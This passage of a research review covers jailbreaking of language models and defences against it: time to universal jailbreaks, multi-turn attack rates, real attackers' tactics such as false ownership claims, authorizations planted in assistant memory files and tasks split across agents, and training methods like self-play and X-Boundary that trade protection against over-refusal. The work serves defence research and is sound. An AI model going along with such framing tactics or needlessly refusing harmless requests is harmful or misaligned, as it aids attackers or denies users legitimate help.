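Progress elsewhere has been slower. *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk about this kind of testing, reports that jailbreaks for less protected requests take about 10 minutes, and that those for different companies' latest models take from about 30 minutes to five hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

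The pattern was similar for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI hardened with GPT-Red. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's account of OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. That would pay for 100 hours of work at the roughly $140 an hour paid to the experts in *Render Before Reading*. Either OpenAI's fixes made the model much harder to break, or the institute's experts are more effective than FAR.AI's methods.

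Neither the longer times nor the short ones can be attributed to synthetic escalation training. The institute credits the progress to several measures that companies added, including new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repairs. Companies seldom publish what they train on, so outsiders can't tell whether a given model learned from synthetic escalation conversations or how it would have performed without them.

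### Cisco's rates and Scale AI's prompts

The headline of Constantin's July 2026 article on Cisco's five-turn attacks on major chatbots gave success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the highest rate in a report Cisco had published in May, which was for a version of xAI's Grok. The May report covers many subjects besides weapons.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports multi-turn attack success rates for 15 closed models. They range from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on reduced Grok's rate to 43.47%. The Claude models' rates were between 11% and 16%. Across all models, Crescendo-style escalation was the least effective of five strategies, at 20.04%, and role-play the most effective, at 29.89%.

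These rates are per attack, and Cisco counted about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Cisco also tested the models without the filters used in finished products.

Conley and Chang describe an attacker who adapts from turn to turn, but don't say whether the attacker was a person or a program. A program seems more likely, because Cisco used its own assessment tool, AI Defense, for a similar test of open-weight models in November 2025, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). The Cisco rates therefore probably aren't evidence about human attackers.

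Scale AI's newer comparison has the opposite gap, because it tests prompts written by people but not conversations. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports on 1,849 prompts that people wrote to get help with cyberattacks. Scale sent them to six models in September 2026, and a model judged whether each reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with 44% of its replies meeting both criteria. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Each prompt was a single message, so a rate below 1% is weak evidence of how the models would do against the same people in a live conversation.

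### What criminals do

In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026), Cisco's security research group Talos studied real attackers rather than testers. It collected prompt logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had left on the attackers' machines. The methods that worked for these attackers were mostly simple.

Many attackers claimed to own the systems they were targeting, or described the work as a security contest or bug bounty. Such claims would count as request framing in Scale's classification of tactics. The models often accepted them without asking for proof. Some attackers also wrote a general authorization into the assistant's memory files, and Mascellino describes a fraud operator whose instructions applied automatically to every later session.

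One inexperienced operator told the model he was testing the defenses of his home network, and it gave him a working tool for flooding targets with traffic. The model objected when later requests made his real purpose clear, but it had already supplied the basic tool. His early messages looked much like those of someone with a legitimate reason to ask, so a model trained to refuse them would also refuse many honest users.

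In another case, a model told the operator of a bulk-email scheme that the plan was close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of his own service. The model dropped its objection and made up another justification, although other evidence in the logs contradicted his claim. Synthetic training conversations usually end at the refusal, so they leave out this kind of reply.

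Hephaestus, an automated attack toolkit, is the clearest example of an attacker splitting a task across sessions and files. It divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Someone after the secret of the detective novel could do the same by asking about the house, the guests and their whereabouts in separate conversations, then working out the flawed alibi themselves. A model trained to detect where a conversation is heading would miss this, because no single conversation heads toward the secret.

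A company could look for such patterns across all of a user's sessions, but the user can move to another service. One attacker in the logs abandoned a model that refused and finished the task with an uncensored one. Developers could also have a synthetic attacker split its tasks this way, but the training examples would have to span several conversations, and the deployed defense would need access to every conversation in an attack.

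## Experiments that change the training data

If defenses trained on synthetic attacks hold up poorly against human attackers, the training data may be the cause. Developers have tried changing the data by adding longer conversations, tactics taken from real users, and attackers that keep learning along with the defender. The main tests of these changes used attacks from programs or fixed sets of prompts, so the evidence about human attackers is still indirect.

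### Conversations instead of single messages

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that reads images as well as text, on single-turn examples and others on synthetic conversations of up to ten turns. They then tested all of them on new multi-turn conversations. GPT-5-nano scored each reply for safety from −3 to 3, and a conversation passed if its average was at least 2.8. Before this training, 12.6% of the model's conversations passed.

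| Training data | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Multi-turn | 41.6% | 55.5% |

Reinforcement learning on single-turn examples reversed about half of the gain from fine-tuning on them, but reinforcement learning on multi-turn data helped a good deal. Part of the multi-turn advantage may come from having more text to learn from, since each training conversation contains about six replies.

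Two published single-turn methods lowered the larger 7B version's multi-turn safety pass rate from 24.7% to 17.7% and 19.5%. Both also did worse on single-turn tests, so the methods themselves may be at fault. A third method, TIS, gained 26 percentage points on single-turn tests and 12 on multi-turn tests, so some of its protection did carry over. A fourth, SaFeR-VLM, reached 55.2% on multi-turn tests, compared with 50.3% for supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn data. Hu and colleagues conclude that multi-turn training is necessary, which is too strong given SaFeR-VLM's result, although their full method scored highest, at 64.9%.

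The paper's own method also had an advantage, because the same kind of generator produced the training and test conversations. On SafeMT, an independent set of conversations, the method raised the 3B model's safety score from 42.3 to 67.0. The paper did not test the models against human attackers.

Evidence from a text-only model is more favorable to single-turn data. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with the representation-rerouting (RR) method using only single-turn attacks. Crescendo's success rate fell from 62% to 30% and Red Queen's from 39.5% to 11.5%, while ActorAttack's fell only from 76% to 63%. Adding multi-turn attacks based on SafeMTData lowered ActorAttack's rate to 15.5% and Crescendo's to 12%. The biggest improvement was against ActorAttack, which had generated the new data. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that RR gave Llama 3 8B little protection against Crescendo,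 so the benefit of single-turn training against multi-turn attacks seems to vary between models.

### Material from people

Developers can use prompts written by humans without paying people to attack every new model. In 2024, *WildTeaming at Scale* collected tactics from chatbot users who had no instructions to break the system. The researchers took single-turn chats that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept about 16,850 prompts that got a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of the prompts and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then looked for those tactics and any new ones in the full set. Merging duplicates left about 5,700 groups of tactics.

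A language model writes each attack from a plain harmful request and a few of these tactics. Against GPT-4, the attacks succeeded on 79.9% of requests, hardly more than the 78.6% for PAIR, an automated attack that revises its own messages. The difference was larger when each method had 30 tries to find several distinct attacks on the same request. Averaged over goals of one to five successes, the rates were 60.1% for these attacks and 44.9% for PAIR. The human tactics seem to have increased the attacks' variety more than their strength, and variety is useful in training data.

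The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with replies. It includes plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, and harmless prompts that resemble each kind. Training on either plain requests or jailbreaks improved resistance to the other, but training on both worked best. The dataset has gaps in its coverage of gradual escalation because single-turn chats can't show what people do after a refusal, and a moderation tool can miss attacks whose individual messages look harmless.

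The conversations from Scale's red-teamers could help fill those gaps. Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning language models on them to make better automated multi-turn attackers. MultiBreak's attackers learned partly from these conversations, so the idea is at least practical. The red-teamers also noted why they chose their approach and what else they tried, so attacker models could learn from their reasoning as well as their messages. But the public version leaves out the target's replies, and a developer would have to recreate them for the attacker to learn how people react to them.

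Training defenses on equal amounts of human and synthetic attack data would show whether the human data is worth its cost. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) ran a related experiment in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, using ordinary answers instead of attacks. They took a public set of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers and had language models answer the same questions. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on answers from people, from one model or from several models, and tested the fine-tuned models with harmful requests wrapped in known jailbreak prompts.

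Training on either human or synthetic answers could weaken the models' existing safety training, even though the questions were ordinary. Models trained on human answers often gave harmful replies of poor quality. For the 8B model, training on answers from a single small model was riskiest, accounting for 36.3% of all the replies that were both harmful and well written. For the 70B model, training on answers from several sources became riskier as the source models got larger. Neither human data nor a wider mix of sources was consistently safer.

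The experiment also measured how unfamiliar human writing is to a language model, using perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. For Llama 3.1 8B, median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on other models' answers and 7.0 on people's answers. The model predicted human text better after training on several models' answers than after training on its own. This is a reason to have several models write synthetic attacks, but attacks may not follow the same pattern as answers, and the human answers were only about a third as long as the synthetic ones.

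### Attackers that keep learning

A fixed dataset can't respond to the model that trains on it, whoever wrote it. Self-play avoids this by training the attacker and the defender together. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues have one model play both roles. Each round works as follows:

1. The attacker gets a plain prompt, which is either harmful or a harmless lookalike. After reasoning privately, it rewrites a harmful prompt to seem innocent or a harmless one to seem suspicious.
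2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, reasons privately and replies.
3. A judge model decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
4. Both roles get rewards, and the shared model updates.

The defender gains *r*_harm for a safe reply and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains *r*_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the defender scores 2 for refusing to name the murderer in the detective novel and −2 for naming the murderer. It scores 2 for telling a reader who wrote the book and 0 for refusing, because the point for a safe reply cancels the penalty for refusing a harmless prompt. The attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed, plus a reward for preserving the original prompt's intent, so the attacker can't just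 turn every prompt into a harmful one.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this game, every reply is safe if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone. In this version, a refusal scores zero and a harmful reply scores less. If any prompt still drew a harmful reply, the attacker would send it, and the defender could do better by refusing, so training would not yet be at equilibrium. However, "safe" means safe according to the judge, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. A defender that refused everything would also satisfy the guarantee.

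An attacker trained against a fixed defender can settle into a few tactics, because repeating a tactic earns the same reward the hundredth time as the first. In one such run, 86.3% of attacks used a single tactic, and the attacker turned very different requests into prompts about disinformation campaigns. In self-play, the defender learned to resist overused tactics, and no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. One learning defender may not always be enough, since Wallace and colleagues needed several to keep GPT-Red's attacks varied.

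Self-play also produced a better defender on many tests. On a set of synthetic jailbreaks, the success rate of attacks on Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 74.2% to 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and to 37.2% after self-play. But self-play had no advantage on DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts collected from real users, where the rate fell from 21.7% to 10.4% with fixed attacks and 10.6% with self-play. Both versions had also trained on ordinary conversation. Without that data, self-play did better on DAN too (4.0%, against 12.2% with fixed attacks), so the result for human-written prompts depends on the other training data.

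DAN consists of prompts that people had already written, and no live attackers tested the models. In multi-turn tests, self-play reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 88% to 62% on Qwen 2.5 3B, from 88% to 80% on the 7B version and from 76% to 66% on the 14B version. The improvements were modest, perhaps because the defender was never trained against gradual escalation, since each round of training had only one message and one reply.

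Other self-play projects include multi-turn attacks in training or testing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first trains an attacker on single messages, then on several turns, where it learns to escalate and to respond to the defender. The defender can then train against this attacker, with a separate reward for helping with harmless requests. *MAGIC* (2026) reports that its attacker-defender training also helped against X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks, although the attacker used in training had no multi-turn fine-tuning.

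Hu and colleagues measured how much a responsive attacker adds. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a "tutor" model reads each reply, scores it and writes the next hostile message to suit. If *r_t* is the score at turn *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward for the conversation is

*R* = λ · min(*r_t*) + (1 − λ) · mean(*r_t*).

Including the minimum score in the reward prevents a good average from hiding one bad reply. If three replies score 0.9 and the last one scores 0.1, the mean is 0.7, but with λ = 0.5 the reward is only 0.4. Removing the tutor's ability to adapt its attacks to the replies lowered the 3B model's pass rate from 55.5% to 51.1%. Removing the initial fine-tuning on synthetic conversations had a much larger effect, lowering the pass rate to 24.5%.

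### Searching for the risky turns

An attacker can also find more varied routes by searching through possible conversations. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUSE* that language models tend to repeat similar attacks because their training biases them toward familiar paths. They add that the models often learn only at the end whether an attack worked, so they rephrase messages instead of changing direction.

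Their attack, MUSE-A, builds a tree of conversations. At each turn, it can broaden the subject, split the request into smaller questions or approach it from another perspective. It chooses the move with the highest value of

*Q*/*N* + λ √(ln *N*_total / *N*).

*N* is how often the search has tried the move, *Q* is how many of those tries led to a success, and *N*_total is how often it has reached this point in the conversation. The first term favors moves that have worked, and the second favors moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose one move has succeeded in 8 of 16 tries and another in 1 of 4. With λ = 1, their values are about 0.93 and 1.12, so the search tries the second move next even though it has a lower success rate.

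The search also estimates how often each turn leads to a successful attack. If the question about where each guest was leads to the murderer's name in 6 of 10 explored conversations, that turn has a risk of 0.6, even if the reply to it revealed nothing. When the risk passes a threshold, the researchers have the model write a safer version of that reply and add both versions to the training data as a pair. They then train the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs from both risky turns and successful attacks. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench.

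| Model | Attack | Original | Ordinary DPO | DPO with risky turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MUSE-A | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MUSE-A | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |

ActorAttack's success rate on Qwen fell sharply even though the training data did not come from ActorAttack, which suggests that earlier intervention can help against an unfamiliar attack. However, the training data came from attacks on Llama, and MUSE-A still succeeded on nearly half the requests against Qwen. Training on attacks collected from one model may not prepare another model for the attacks that work on it.

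Yan and colleagues used people to check the judge's decisions, but not to attack the models. They also train their defense on a fixed collection of attacks, and recommend repeated rounds of attack and training as a next step. Changing replies to innocent-looking questions could make a model overcautious. The usefulness tests in their main comparison wouldn't reveal this problem, because they cover mathematics, general knowledge and conversation.

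### The cost in refusals

Suppose a developer trains the novel's chatbot only on conversations that lead toward the murderer's name and end in a refusal. The chatbot could learn to refuse when an answer would expose the murderer, or to refuse whenever someone mentions the murder, since both rules fit the data. Adding conversations about cooking or travel wouldn't rule out either one, because they never mention a murder. If the chatbot learns the second rule, it might refuse to tell a parent whether the book is too violent for a child.

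Scale's red-teamers had seen this kind of failure with RR and latent adversarial training (LAT). Liu and colleagues later measured a much more extreme case in Llama 3.1 8B, where LAT almost eliminated harmful replies but cut the share of harmless test prompts the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

X-Boundary, the defense from Lu and colleagues, gives the model examples of sensitive questions it should answer. They took 500 harmless prompts that sound suspicious, had GPT-4o answer them, and trained with a combination of three losses:

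*L* = *c_r* *L_r* + *c_e* *L_e* + *c_s* *L_s*.

*L_r* and *L_e* work as in RR, preserving the model's internal activity on harmless examples and disrupting it on harmful ones. The new part is *L_s*, the average of

max(0, cos(*R*_refusal, *R*_harmless)),

where *R*_refusal is the activity on a refusal of a harmful request and *R*_harmless is the activity on one of the suspicious-sounding but harmless exchanges. Like RR's loss, it pushes the two toward right angles. Over the course of training, the weights *c_e* and *c_s* shrink while *c_r* grows, so the emphasis moves from disrupting and separating to preserving what should stay the same.

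Lu and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time to Qwen 2.5 7B. The table's ActorAttack column gives the attack's success rate, and the other columns give the share of harmless prompts the model refused. Programs generated the PHTest and OR-Bench prompts, while people wrote the XSTest and OKTest prompts.

| Training | ActorAttack | PHTest | OR-Bench | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
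| None | 76.0% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 19.3% |
| Single-turn attacks | 63.0% | 14.7% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 19.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks added | 15.5% | 43.7% | 34.0% | 20.4% | 26.0% |
| Harmless prompts added | 15.5% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 18.0% | 28.3% |
| Separation loss added (X-Boundary) | 17.5% | 15.0% | 5.3% | 10.4% | 16.7% |

Training on the multi-turn attacks provided most of the protection and caused most of the extra refusals. Adding synthetic harmless prompts greatly reduced refusals on the two machine-written tests but barely changed them on the two human-written ones. The benefits of synthetic data can therefore fail to carry over to human writing even when the users are harmless. The separation loss reduced refusals on all four tests but lowered protection against ActorAttack by two percentage points.

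Lu and colleagues found that adding more harmless prompts to the training data reduced refusals but sharply raised the success rate of multi-turn attacks. X-Boundary also worked well on the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, where ActorAttack succeeded 25.0% of the time and the model refused 8.3% of PHTest prompts. With ordinary fine-tuning on SafeMTData, the attack succeeded 52.0% of the time and the model refused 62.7% of the prompts. All multi-turn attacks in these tests were automated.

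The rewards in self-play discourage over-refusal, and the defender's private reasoning can also reduce it. Llama 3.1 8B answered 93.6% of harmless prompts disguised as jailbreaks after self-play with reasoning, but only 52.8% without it.
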